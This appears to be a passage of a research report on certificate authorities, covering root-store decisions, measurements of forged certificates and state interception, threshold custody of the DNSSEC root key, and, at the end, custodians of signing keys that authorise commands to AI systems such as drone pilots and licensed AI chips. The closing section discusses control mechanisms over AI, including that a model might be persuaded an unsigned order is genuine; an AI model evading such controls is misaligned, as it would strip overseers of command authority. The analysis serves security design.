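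The best defence of the different treatment is that DarkMatter had built its CA inside the company accused of hacking, and the CA relied on that company's other units to protect its systems. Comodo had run a CA for years before the purchase, and nobody has shown that it shared staff or equipment with NSO. Francisco Partners also had much more to lose. It says on its website that Sectigo has issued over 91 million certificates and serves more than 200,000 customers. An investor would be foolish to risk such a business to help one client intercept traffic, especially a business it would hope to resell.

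This defence reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a majority owner can replace managers and issue orders. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 criteria, under which close ties through ownership alone are enough for removal. The criteria can be applied to such an owner in two ways. Mozilla could find the CA "closely tied" to a spyware company and remove it, or it could use the common-funder item, which is only one concern among several and, read literally, does not cover an investment firm.

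When Francisco Partners sold Sectigo to another investment firm in 2020, Ben Wilson (2020) judged that the sale complied with Mozilla's policy. By then, the link with NSO had ended.

### Beijing CA

Discussion of an application from Beijing CA, a Chinese state-owned company, began on 30 November 2022, the day Mozilla announced its decision on TrustCor. In *Public Discussion of BJCA's CA inclusion request*, Ben Wilson (2022) invited comments, and within hours Seifried had found a report on Beijing CA's One Pass software. Insikt Group, a team of security researchers, had found that the software showed "characteristics consistent with" unwanted software and spyware.

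In *Public Discussion of BJCA's CA Inclusion Request* (2022), Reardon questioned Beijing CA about its earlier response to the report. After the usual six weeks, Mozilla was still not satisfied. In *Public Discussion re* (2023), Ben Wilson extended the discussion by three weeks to learn more about the software and the company's operational and management controls.

Beijing CA went through Kathleen Wilson's draft criteria item by item. In its *Response to CA root inclusion considerations*, it denied any affiliation with companies engaged in spyware, network monitoring or espionage. It said it had developed One Pass itself, as a tool for using digital certificates, and did not intend to collect users' private information.

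Mozilla later added Beijing CA's two roots to its store. This appears more lenient than its treatment of TrustCor. TrustCor had denied putting the spyware in its app, whereas Beijing CA had written the suspicious software and distributed it under its own name. If Insikt's finding was enough for reasonable suspicion, Mozilla should have refused the application.

But the finding about One Pass was weaker than the evidence about Measurement Systems. Software for certificates and smartcards often needs deep access to a computer, so it can look like spyware when it isn't. AppCensus had observed the Measurement Systems kit sending out people's data, and its maker had disguised the code. Beijing CA had not hidden its connection with One Pass, and it answered the criteria directly, while TrustCor kept changing its account of its owners. A reasonable person could therefore find the suspicion adequate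 for TrustCor but not for Beijing CA, though Mozilla's standard is too vague to determine how strong a suspicion must be.

### Evidence, size or nationality

The criteria give some support to Gutmann's charge that browser makers are biased against Chinese and Middle Eastern CAs. They require CAs from low-scoring countries to answer an extra item, and they make all CAs depend on American export rules. An American owner of a spyware company kept its CA, while an Emirati one was refused.

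The full record fits the charge less well. Mozilla removed TrustCor, which reporters had linked to American agencies, and admitted Beijing CA. Clements (2025), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Chrome Root Store Inclusion Application Decision*, announced Google's 2025 decision to admit TrustAsia, another Chinese CA. The Stack (2025) reports that Google dropped Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock that year for repeated compliance failures, after dropping Entrust in 2024. Entrust and Symantec were both large American CAs. Nationality does not decide every case, though it may affect how readily people believe an accusation.

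The charge that large CAs get better treatment is more convincing. Under its criteria, Mozilla considers a current CA's value when the concerns are second-tier, and Google considers value in every case. Symantec's customers got a long transition. Comodo is the most troubling example, because its owner's tie to spyware was public and at least as direct as some of the ties over which smaller CAs lost their place.

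Root programs can reasonably defend removing a large CA slowly, because dropping one with hundreds of thousands of customers overnight would break sites that people need and could teach users to ignore warnings. But this does not justify ignoring an owner's other businesses. A root program could ask a large CA to prove it is separate from its sister company, or require the owner to sell one of the two, without breaking any websites.

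Differences in evidence explain the treatment of Blue Coat's intermediate well, Beijing CA fairly well, and Comodo only in part. Mozilla had no written criteria in 2017, so the omission may reflect the lack of a rule rather than favouritism. The next such purchase will be a better test. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the result unless Mozilla publishes its finding on each item, as Beijing CA did with its answers. The criteria do not require Mozilla to do this.

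## Measurements of false certificates and of detection

No public evidence confirms that any of the CAs discussed so far knowingly gave a spy agency a false certificate. Such help may be rare, or spies may hide it well. Individual cases can't show which is true, because many were discovered largely by luck. Several studies have instead examined large numbers of connections, certificates or root stores.

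### Forged certificates in real traffic

The best-known count of false certificates comes from *Analyzing Forged SSL Certificates in the Wild*, by Huang, Rice and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook. They tested connections to Facebook from November 2012 to March 2013. Because a website can't normally see which certificate a visitor's browser has received, the researchers added a small Flash program to a random sample of page views. The program opened a second connection to Facebook and sent back a copy of the certificate it received. Of the 3,447,719 usable certificates, 6,845 (about 0.2%) were not Facebook's.

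Software from four antivirus makers produced 5,638 of the forgeries, or 82%. Many others came from company firewalls, school and library filters, and parental controls. An adware company produced 330. One family of malware produced at least 117, on computers in 45 countries. Five of the malware's certificates named VeriSign as their issuer, but VeriSign confirmed that it had not signed them.

In *Forged SSL Certificates Pervasive on the Internet* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier initially presented the 0.2% as a measure of forgery in general. He later corrected himself because the great majority of this interception happens on the user's own computer or inside a company's network.

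Huang and colleagues identified no forged certificates that a trusted CA had signed. But they sorted the certificates mainly by the issuer's name and could not explain them all. Two of the unexplained ones named the Oneida Nation, a Native American tribe in Wisconsin. The test also failed in 36% of the reports because the Flash program could not open its connection. The cause was probably a firewall in most cases, and networks with strict firewalls are a likely place to find interception equipment. An attacker who knew about the test could have evaded it by not intercepting Flash connections.

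The study could detect mass interception much better than targeted spying. Suppose a billion people used the site, each sampled connection came from a different person, and an agency intercepted 300,000 users' connections throughout the study. That is roughly the number of internet addresses in the DigiNotar attack. The sample would then contain about a thousand victims. If the agency intercepted only 100 people, the sample would miss all of them about 71% of the time. Huang and colleagues expected real attackers to concentrate on particular places or a few valuable targets.

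*TLS Proxies* (2014) describes running the test inside advertisements bought from Google to reach more people. This also let the researchers choose which countries to test, and they targeted China, Ukraine, Russia, Egypt and Pakistan. They also cite a project that had checked 15,000 Android app sessions and found one case of interception, in an analytics app. But even a test aimed at the right country will detect nothing if the interceptor targets only a few people's connections to one email service.

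### Kazakhstan's own root

In July 2019, Kazakhstan began intercepting its citizens' traffic without the help of a trusted CA. Internet providers texted customers, telling them to install a government root certificate, supposedly for their security. Installing it made their browsers accept the government's false certificates. Customers who didn't install it couldn't open most of the affected sites, because those sites had instructed browsers not to let users click past a certificate warning.

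Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*, found a way to measure the interception from abroad. The system read the name of the requested site in the first message of each connection, and it acted on connections entering the country as well as those leaving it. The researchers could therefore connect to any suitable server in Kazakhstan, ask it for facebook.com, and see whether the reply contained a certificate from the government's root. They tested 6,736 servers and found interception on the path to 459 of them (7%) from North America and 1,598 (24%) from a rented server inside Kazakhstan. By limiting how far their messages could travel, they traced the system to the network of Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest provider.

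The researchers tried 10,000 popular domains, and 37 triggered interception. Google owned 20 of these and Facebook 7, and most of the others were also social media or communication sites. The researchers thought this pointed to surveillance rather than the protection against fraud that the providers had promised. The system ran on and off for 21 days and stopped on 7 August. Two weeks later, Firefox and Chrome blocked the root certificate, even for users who had installed it.

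These figures describe network routes and do not give the number of victims. The researchers asked some of the affected companies how many users the system had intercepted, but none could share data. The test would also have missed a system that targeted less popular sites.

CT would not have prevented any of this, because browsers do not require proof of logging for certificates issued under roots that users install themselves. But interception on this scale was impossible to hide, and someone reported it on Mozilla's bug tracker a day after it began.

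Kazakhstan asked Mozilla to include a government root in its store around the end of 2015, when it first planned to intercept traffic. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and because it feared that the root would be used for interception. A trusted root would have let the government intercept traffic without requiring citizens to install anything. The government still intercepted traffic after the refusal, but it had to do so openly, which is good evidence that refusing a suspicious CA can protect people.

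The practice later resumed. *Kazakhstan*, a report by OONI, which measures internet censorship with the help of volunteers, found interception of at least 14 domains on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024. The domains included Russian news sites and Pinterest. OONI's volunteers tested a different list of sites, so these figures do not show that the government had become less ambitious since 2019. Firefox already blocked the root certificates involved.

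Sundara Raman and colleagues list three earlier cases of large-scale interception by states or attackers, in Iran (2011), Syria (2011) and China (2013). Only the interception in Iran used a certificate that browsers accepted, which came from DigiNotar, a CA that had been hacked. No trusted CA knowingly helped in any of these cases or in Kazakhstan.

Roots outside the public stores are also common on ordinary computers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) collected 1.17 million such roots from volunteers' computers in a nationwide study, *Rusted Anchors*, and traced them to 5,005 organisations. Yiming Zhang (2022) suggested in *Investigating hidden root certificates in the wild* that computers should keep these roots separate from the system's own, or trust them less. Root programs can't vet the organisations behind these roots, and someone who can add a root to a target's computer doesn't need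 to corrupt a CA.

### Who runs the CAs

The name on a CA's certificate does not reliably show who controls the CA. When Chrome stopped trusting Symantec, it had to block 58 roots under eight organisations' names, seven of which gave no direct sign of a connection with Symantec. *What’s in a Name?*, by Ma, Mason and colleagues, describes Fides, a system they built to find such connections automatically. Fides compares the format of the certificates that CAs issue, the servers they use and their audit statements, then groups the CAs that seem to share an operator.

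The researchers applied Fides to 2.9 billion certificates from the CT logs. They corrected the operator recorded for 241 CA certificates and identified the operator of about 650 more. They also tested Fides on CAs that Mozilla had already investigated. According to Ma's slides, also titled *What's in a Name?*, it detected 48 of 103 issuers and made no false matches. A match is therefore strong evidence of a shared operator, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence against one. The work also exposed an intermediate CA that the CA Camerfirma had not properly disclosed. Mozilla removed Camerfirma in 2021, after a long series of misissued certificates.

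Ma and colleagues define control as possession of the hardware that holds the signing key, which may differ from legal ownership. Their approach suits a case like StartCom, whose certificates began to resemble WoSign's after WoSign secretly bought it. It would not have revealed TrustCor's investors or DarkMatter's hacking, because neither would have changed the certificates.

### Why roots are removed

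*Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) collected 619 past versions of ten root stores and identified six CAs that Mozilla had removed since 2010 because of urgent security concerns.

| CA | Mozilla removed its roots | Main reason | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | October 2011 | An intruder issued false certificates | Removed it 37 days earlier |
| CNNIC | July 2017, after rejecting its new certificates from 2015 | It gave MCS an unconstrained intermediate | Removed it 944 days later |
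| WoSign | November 2017 | It backdated certificates and hid its purchase of StartCom | Removed it 53 days earlier |
| StartCom | November 2017 | It belonged to WoSign and shared its systems | Removed it 53 days earlier |
| Procert | November 2017 | It broke the rules repeatedly | Had never trusted it for websites |
| Certinomis | July 2019 | It gave StartCom's certificates a new route to trust, among other faults | Still trusted it in 2021 |

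The dates are approximate because they come from published versions of each store. In DigiNotar's case, Mozilla had already sent users an update in August 2011.

Only DigiNotar's removal followed a known attack on the public, and DigiNotar was itself a victim. The other five CAs had been careless, dishonest or persistently non-compliant. We can't use this record to measure how often CAs spy, because root programs remove CAs for the faults they find, and a backdated certificate is much easier to find than a secret agreement with an agency. The record also leaves out DarkMatter, which never had its own root in Mozilla's store.

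Mozilla's decisions reach some users late because the Linux systems that copy its root store often lag. Amazon Linux was on average more than four significant updates behind, and it kept CNNIC's roots for 571 days after Mozilla removed them. Most of these copies also can't apply a distrust-after date, so they have to accept a root completely or drop it. Debian, a popular Linux system, dropped eleven Symantec roots in 2020 and restored them after users complained. *No Root Store Left Behind* proposes attaching to each root certificate a small program with exact rules for when to trust that certificate, so that every copy could apply the same limits. For now, a CA that has lost Firefox's trust may still be useful to someone attacking a server that uses an old copy of the root store.

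### Proof of logging and its limits

Browsers are now much better at exposing false certificates than they were at the time of Huang and colleagues' study. Chrome, desktop Firefox and Safari now require proof that a certificate has been publicly logged, though Safari's requirement covers only certificates issued since October 2018. An agency that wants to impersonate a website to these users with a trusted CA's help normally has to enter its false certificate in a public log first.

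Chrome's built-in key pins for Google's sites exposed CNNIC's intermediate certificate on the first weekend that MCS used it. Browsers used to let any website pin its own keys but have dropped this feature, so most other sites now depend on someone reading the logs.

Other software is less strict. According to Cloudflare, most programs that look up domain names over an encrypted connection don't require proof that a certificate has been logged. An attacker who impersonates a DNS resolver can see which sites a person visits and send that person to the wrong addresses.

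The browsers' logging rules don't cover email or code-signing certificates either, so false ones wouldn't need to appear in the logs that website owners watch. A false email certificate could make a forged message appear to carry a colleague's valid signature, and a false code-signing certificate could make malware look like a known company's software.

Root stores that serve several purposes make this worse. Mozilla vets CAs only for websites and email, but Linux systems have often copied its list into a single file that programs use for everything. When Debian dropped the Symantec roots, it broke NuGet, a Microsoft tool for installing software components, which relied on them to check code signatures. As Ma and colleagues point out, any CA in Mozilla's store could therefore issue, without supervision, code-signing certificates that such systems accept.

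Some CAs also leave outsiders little to study. In 2021, six of the roots that only Microsoft trusted had few certificates in the logs, fewer than 100 in most cases. Such a CA may have few customers or may not log all its certificates, and the logs alone can't show which.

### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1

The Croatian CA Fina issued certificates for Cloudflare's DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, and the first public report of them came on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate was issued on 18 February 2024. The certificates were in the logs and should have been easy to spot. They named a fictitious company, TEST D.D., and domains such as ssltest5 and test11.hr, most of which were unregistered, and 1.1.1.1 is one of the best-known addresses on the internet.

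Cloudflare's timeline shows that Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven lasted between 9 and 102 days. At least one unrevoked certificate existed on about 144 days, from late September to early November 2024 and from late May to early September 2025.

Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before anyone complained. Its staff may have noticed the mistake each time and still repeated it for a year and a half. They may instead have been cleaning up after a test, in which case Fina's checks missed the mistake twelve times in a row.

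Few root stores included Fina, and Cloudflare named only Microsoft's and an EU list of trust services. In 2021, Ma and colleagues had already listed Fina among the roots that only Microsoft accepted, with an application to Mozilla still pending. Mozilla's slower admission process thus protected Firefox users, although nobody had accused Fina of disloyalty.

Cloudflare missed the certificates partly because it had no alerts for IP addresses. It also had not switched on alerts for all its domains, because it had so many names and certificates of its own that its staff could not review every alert, and it had not built good enough filters.

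A user posted about the certificates on Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misjudged them, and it began to investigate only after a message to a public mailing list later on 3 September. Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, also told Mozilla's mailing list about the certificates that day and noted that three were still valid. Fina revoked those three the next morning, about 18 hours after Cloudflare first contacted it.

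Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most DNS programs would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them. Chrome, Safari and Firefox did not trust Fina, so their logging rules gave it little reason to log anything. Fina described the publication as a consequence of its error. A dishonest CA in Fina's position could have kept the certificates out of the logs, and they would still have worked against DNS programs that used Microsoft's root store. Cloudflare recommended that root programs consider requiring every CA to log its certificates. This would help against careless CAs, but a dishonest one could ignore the rule unless client software also required proof of logging.

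### Why few detections prove little

Suppose that a trusted CA has helped spies N times, and that each operation independently has a probability q of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is

(1 − q)^N.

If q is 50%, five operations would all stay secret only about 3% of the time, so a clean public record would be good evidence that there had been very few. If q is 1%, even 100 operations would all stay secret 37% of the time, so the same record would be compatible with regular spying.

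Nobody knows q, and it must vary widely with the target. The attack in Iran and the interception in Kazakhstan showed that it is high for mass interception. It is probably also high for a false certificate aimed at Chrome users of a large website whose owner reads the logs carefully. The months of unnoticed interception at jabber.ru suggest that it is much lower for a small chat service. Since an agency has reason to choose the targets for which q is lowest, outsiders would struggle to tell whether false certificates are rare or just carefully targeted.

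The measurements support fairly well the conclusion that trusted CAs are not routinely helping states intercept the public's connections to popular websites. They can't show how often targeted spying of this kind happens. A low rate is plausible because agencies often have easier methods, but nobody has counted the cases.

Better evidence could come from the logs, where old certificates can still be inspected. After the Fina affair, Cloudflare checked all the logged certificates for its own names and found no other unauthorised ones. If ministries, newspapers and human rights groups did the same and also found nothing, that would be evidence that logged false certificates are rare, even against the people spies most want to watch.

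## Dividing a key among several custodians

In every case so far, browser makers had to decide whether to trust one organisation with a whole signing key. An alternative is to divide the power to sign among several custodians, so that no single custodian has to be fully trusted. In a k-of-n scheme, any k of the n custodians can use the key together, but fewer than k cannot.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual way of splitting a secret. To require three custodians, the scheme gives each one a different point on a parabola, and the secret is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis. Three points determine a parabola, so any three custodians can work out the secret. Two custodians learn nothing, because a parabola through their points could cross the axis at any height. A key can also stay whole inside a locked device that works only when a set number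 of custodians present their cards. The best-documented example is the key at the top of the internet's domain-name system.

### The root zone's two keys

DNSSEC, a security extension to the domain-name system, lets software check that nobody has altered the answers it gets from that system. As with website certificates, the check follows a chain of signatures. The chain starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com and .nl. The software has to accept the root's key signing key (KSK) without further proof.

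ICANN, the American non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the KSK through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) explains that the American company Verisign signs the list of domains with a separate zone signing key, and the KSK signs Verisign's keys. Nobody who helps control access to one key may do so for the other. Someone who misused the KSK could approve a false zone key and, if they also controlled a victim's connection, forge answers for any domain.

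### A signing ceremony, step by step

IANA usually holds four signing ceremonies a year, in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia.

1. A month or two beforehand, according to CircleID (2023), Verisign prepares a file of the public keys for the next calendar quarter and sends it to IANA.
2. On the day, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open a secure room containing two safes, which RIPE NCC (2020) describes.
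3. A safe security controller opens the safe that holds the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device with the KSK inside. Another controller opens the safe that holds the smart cards, each in its own deposit box.
4. Three outside key-holders, called crypto officers, unlock their boxes with metal keys they have brought with them. Each box also needs a key that the administrator holds, according to Stackscale.
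5. The participants insert the three cards into the HSM one at a time and enter a PIN.
6. The ceremony software checks Verisign's file and displays the keys and the file's hash. The HSM then signs the keys.
7. The participants deactivate the HSM and lock everything away.

This takes at least seven people: the administrator, the witness, two controllers and three officers. An outside auditor attends, and anyone can watch online. IANA (2026) reported its sixteenth consecutive audit of the KSK without exceptions.

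Each site has seven crypto officers, and any three are enough for the key signing key (KSK) to be used. Another seven outsiders, the recovery key share holders, keep smart cards in places they choose around the world. If the production systems failed, five of the seven would have to bring their cards to a facility to decrypt a backup of the KSK. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires the share holders to prove every year that they still have their cards.

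### Recruiting the key-holders

Candidates send IANA a statement of interest, which it reviews when a place becomes vacant. Under its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA looks for integrity, sound judgement and an understanding of the domain-name system, and seeks geographic and cultural diversity across the group. The work is unpaid, though IANA offers travel support and a stipend. Candidates must not come from an organisation affiliated with root zone management, which means ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) also barred affiliates of the US Department of Commerce, which supervised the root zone at the time, but the current criteria do not mention the department.

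A background check goes back at least three years and covers employment, references, education and, where the law allows, credit records. IANA repeats the check at least every five years. IANA may reject a candidate for misrepresentation, very poor references or signs of financial irresponsibility, among other reasons.

These checks are better at catching a fraudster than someone who seems honest but answers to an intelligence service. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists espionage and sabotage among the internal threats its personnel policy is meant to reduce, but the published criteria do not cover ties to governments or surveillance companies. Mozilla would ask about such ties if a CA had them.

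IANA relies more on choosing people from different countries. The seven officers at each site come from seven countries, according to IANA's current list, *Trusted Community Representatives*. Those for the Virginia site are from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. The seven recovery key share holders are slightly less varied, since two are American. IANA can retire officers after five years, but one officer and three of the recovery key share holders have served since 2010.

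### The change of key in October 2026

IANA replaced the KSK on 11 October 2026, for only the second time since 2010. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

The old key, made in 2016, no longer signs anything, but software still accepts it, so the custodians have to protect both keys. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal from the root zone for 22 March. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists its deletion for 29 April and the creation of the next key for the following day.

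### The chance that enough custodians are disloyal

Suppose that each of seven custodians is disloyal with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is disloyal is about 30%, which would be the risk if any one of them could use the key alone. With a threshold of three, misuse takes three disloyal custodians. The chance that three particular custodians are disloyal and the other four are loyal is 0.05^3 × 0.95^4, or about 0.01%. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven, which gives 0.36%. Adding the small chances of four or more brings the total to about 0.4%. In general, for n custodians who are each disloyal with probability p, the chance that at least k are disloyal is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

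C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

If there is also a 2% chance that one state or owner controls all seven custodians, the risk of misuse rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0038, or about 2.4%. This is six times as high as before, and most of it comes from common control. Better vetting that halved each custodian's own risk to 2.5% would reduce the total only to 2.05%. Halving the chance of common control would reduce it to 1.4%.

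This can happen even if no custodian looks worse individually. If each still has a 5% risk of being disloyal, but 2 percentage points of that risk come from a shared master, the chance of three or more disloyal custodians is about 2.1%. Individual background checks would find nothing different, because the danger comes from what the custodians have in common.

Limiting how many custodians any one power can control reduces the risk. If the state in the example could control only two of the seven, it would still need one more, and the total risk would be about 0.8%. If it could control only one, the risk would be 0.43%, almost as low as with no common control. This is a good argument for choosing seven officers from seven countries, but people from different countries can still have the same employer or funder, just as TrustCor and Measurement Systems had the same officers.

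### IANA's one in a million

The practice statement also uses a 5% rate of dishonesty and puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million. That figure is plausible if everyone acts independently. With one administrator, one witness and two possible controllers for each safe, the chance would be 0.38% × 5% × 5% × 9.75% × 9.75%, or about one in 11 million.

But the administrator, witness and controllers are on ICANN's side of the arrangement. If their employer told all of them to cooperate, they would count as one custodian instead of four. If the employer had the same 5% chance of being disloyal, the risk would be 5% × 0.38%, about one in 5,300, and the outside officers would provide most of the protection.

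Even the protection these officers provide depends partly on procedure, because ICANN keeps their cards in its own buildings. In March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling, Kim Davies, who runs IANA, told a technical mailing list that the facilities had been designed so that staff could hold a ceremony without them, either by using keys the officers had sent ahead or by drilling open the deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model.

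ICANN went ahead with the ceremony that April, with seven people in the room. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Kühne, 2020) reports that four officers had sent their keys to different members of staff. The scheme still required three cards, but employees of one organisation now controlled all of them. The officers agreed to this and watched remotely, and ICANN streamed the ceremony. Nothing suggests that anyone misused the KSK, but the episode shows that the officers cannot physically stop ICANN from using it. Their presence mainly makes it hard for ICANN to use it unnoticed. The current practice statement still allows departures from the normal controls in an emergency if managers consent and the changes are documented and communicated.

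### Misuse against obstruction

Custodians can also do harm by refusing to sign. If three of seven must take part, five can block a lawful signature by refusing, because only two are left. In general, when k of n custodians must take part, n − k + 1 refusals block a signature, so raising k makes the key harder to misuse but lets fewer custodians block its lawful use.

For illustration, the table assumes seven custodians, each with a 5% chance of being disloyal and a 10% chance of refusing or being unable to attend. It calculates the chance of a blocked signature by assuming that custodians refuse independently.

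| Threshold k | Chance of misuse, no common control | Chance of misuse, 2% chance of common control | Refusals needed to block | Chance of a blocked signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | 7 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 6.3% | 6 | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 2.4% | 5 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 2.0% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 2 | 15% |
| 7 | under 0.00001% | 2.0% | 1 | 52% |

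Without common control, raising the threshold from three to four cuts the risk of misuse by a factor of about nineteen but makes a blocked signature about fifteen times as likely, which may be acceptable. With common control, the same change lowers the risk of misuse only from 2.4% to 2.0% and increases the risk of a blocked signature just as much. No threshold can bring the risk of misuse below 2%, because whoever controls all seven custodians can meet any threshold, and could also order all seven to refuse to sign.

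A single event can also obstruct a ceremony by keeping many officers away. If absences were independent, five of the seven officers would be unavailable about once in 5,700 ceremonies. Ten years after the first ceremony, the pandemic kept nearly all of them away at once. ICANN had spread its officers around the world to reduce risk, but this made it harder to assemble them when travel stopped.

ICANN's last resort in 2020 was to stop signing the root zone and ask network operators to switch off their checks. Murphy (2020) reports in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that ICANN expected many operators not to do so in time. Since so much depends on the routine signature, a low threshold of three is sensible. The higher threshold of five protects the backup, which IANA hopes never to need.

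Signing in advance makes obstruction less dangerous. The April 2020 ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so ICANN did not need another ceremony that year. If IANA lost the KSK altogether, Verisign would have signatures for at least 33 more days, and IANA aims to publish a replacement key within 48 hours. The drawback is that a thief could also get the signatures early.

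### What splitting cannot fix

The officers' cards unlock the KSK, but the HSM holds the whole key, so a flaw or hidden function in the device could leak it even if seven honest people were watching. Every copy of the old key was in one manufacturer's devices, and in April 2023 IANA learned that the manufacturer was leaving the business. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), the devices could not transfer a key to another maker's product. IANA generated a new key on the old devices that month but later abandoned it, and in 2024 it generated the current key on devices from another supplier, Thales.

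Verisign had used the same discontinued product for its zone key and also moved to Thales, as Wessels (2025) announced in *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*. The two keys have separate staff, but a fault by one manufacturer could affect both.

Both of IANA's facilities are in the United States, so an American court or agency could reach all the hardware regardless of the officers' nationalities. Kühne considers sites elsewhere but warns that each would cost money, need staff and give attackers another target. The options the US government put forward in 2008 included a more radical design, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each have held a share of the KSK. Organisations in different countries would have been harder for one government to control than seven cards in one building, though probably slower to assemble.

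The officers also all rely on the same software. IANA uses one set of key management software to create keys and process Verisign's requests, and everyone in the room sees what it displays. If the supplier or someone else had altered the software, it could show the right hash while sending the HSM a different file to sign. Adding officers would not help unless some of them checked the file with independently written software on another machine.

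Finally, custodians may sign whatever they are handed, and all seven could be loyal and attentive yet still approve a key that someone else was about to misuse. The displayed hash lets people confirm that the file is the one Verisign sent, but they cannot tell from it whether an intruder has copied the matching private keys or whether Verisign will use those keys to sign a false entry. The officers never see the root zone entries, because Verisign signs them later.

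## Choosing custodians of keys that authorise commands to AI systems

An AI command key would be used to sign instructions for an AI system that obeys only signed ones. The key's custodians would be approving actions, whereas the officers who guard the root zone's key only approve other keys.

### A signed order to a drone fleet

Suppose a defence ministry owns a fleet of armed drones with AI pilots, and the drones act only on orders signed by the ministry's operations office. An order could then work as follows.

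1. An officer writes the order. It names the drones, the area, the permitted actions and the time at which the order expires.
2. The office's custodians read the order and check its hash on separate machines. If enough of them agree, they present their cards and a hardware module signs the order.
3. Each drone checks the signature against a public key that the ministry installed beforehand. It also checks the order's serial number, so that nobody can send an old order again.
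4. If everything matches, the drone's software passes the order to the AI pilot. Otherwise it discards the order.

Ordinary software checks the signature and either accepts or rejects it. It rejects a forged signature even if someone could persuade an AI model that the order is genuine.

A valid signature does not prove that the order is lawful, or even that the officer still had the authority to give it. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in payments in *Provable Authority*. A finance director may sign under a delegation that the company has since amended, and an AI agent may sign a payment that differs from the one a person approved. To address this, their employer, ChainIT, sells a system that ties each approval to a hash of the exact transaction, checks the signer's authority again just before the money moves, and issues a single-use permit. The drones could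 use the same checks, except when they were out of radio contact and couldn't receive word that the ministry had recently dismissed the officer.

### What exists and what is only proposed

No government is publicly known to run a complete system like this, but some of its parts exist.

AI developers already rank the people whose instructions a model should follow. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has an authority level, and the model should give priority to the higher one when two conflict. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules at the top. OpenAI (2025) calls this ranking the chain of command in the October version of the specification. Anthropic uses a similar document, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in training its Claude models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California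 Law Review, gives the order as Anthropic first, then the operators who deploy Claude, then users.

Models learn these rankings in training, which makes the rankings less dependable than a signature check. The rankings also give a great deal of power to whoever holds the highest level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that this party can change the other rules. Lawfare published a similar criticism of Anthropic, which keeps ultimate authority over a document it calls a constitution, though the name suggests something public. Mowshowitz thought it too early to make that document hard to amend, but noted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic had not settled who was in charge of amending it.

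Engineers are also working on signed permissions for AI agents that act for people online. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting websites verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. In some designs that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys, the agent never holds a password or key. A custodian holds it, checks the agent's permission and carries out the operation itself. Common standards were still at an early stage when *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) listed several internet drafts on the subject, including one for agents acting on behalf of users.

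Licensing keys for AI chips are further from use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed chips that stop working unless they have an unused licence from a regulator. It estimated that existing chips with certain common security features could support this within a year, though an attacker with physical access might still defeat it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and enforces rules on it. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its keys. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips covered by a treaty should accept new rules only if all or most of the member states have signed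 them.

The custodians of such a key would have considerable power even if they never signed anything improper. In one version, a chip stops working unless it receives a signed update about every three months, so if enough states refused to sign, they could shut down every chip under the treaty.

Public American military policy covers authority over AI systems but not the keys that authorise commands to them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also ordered an update within 90 days to the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but no update was publicly known by early December 2026. The memorandum does not mention signed orders or custodians for the signing keys, though it promised a classified annex. The subject is becoming more urgent, as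 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

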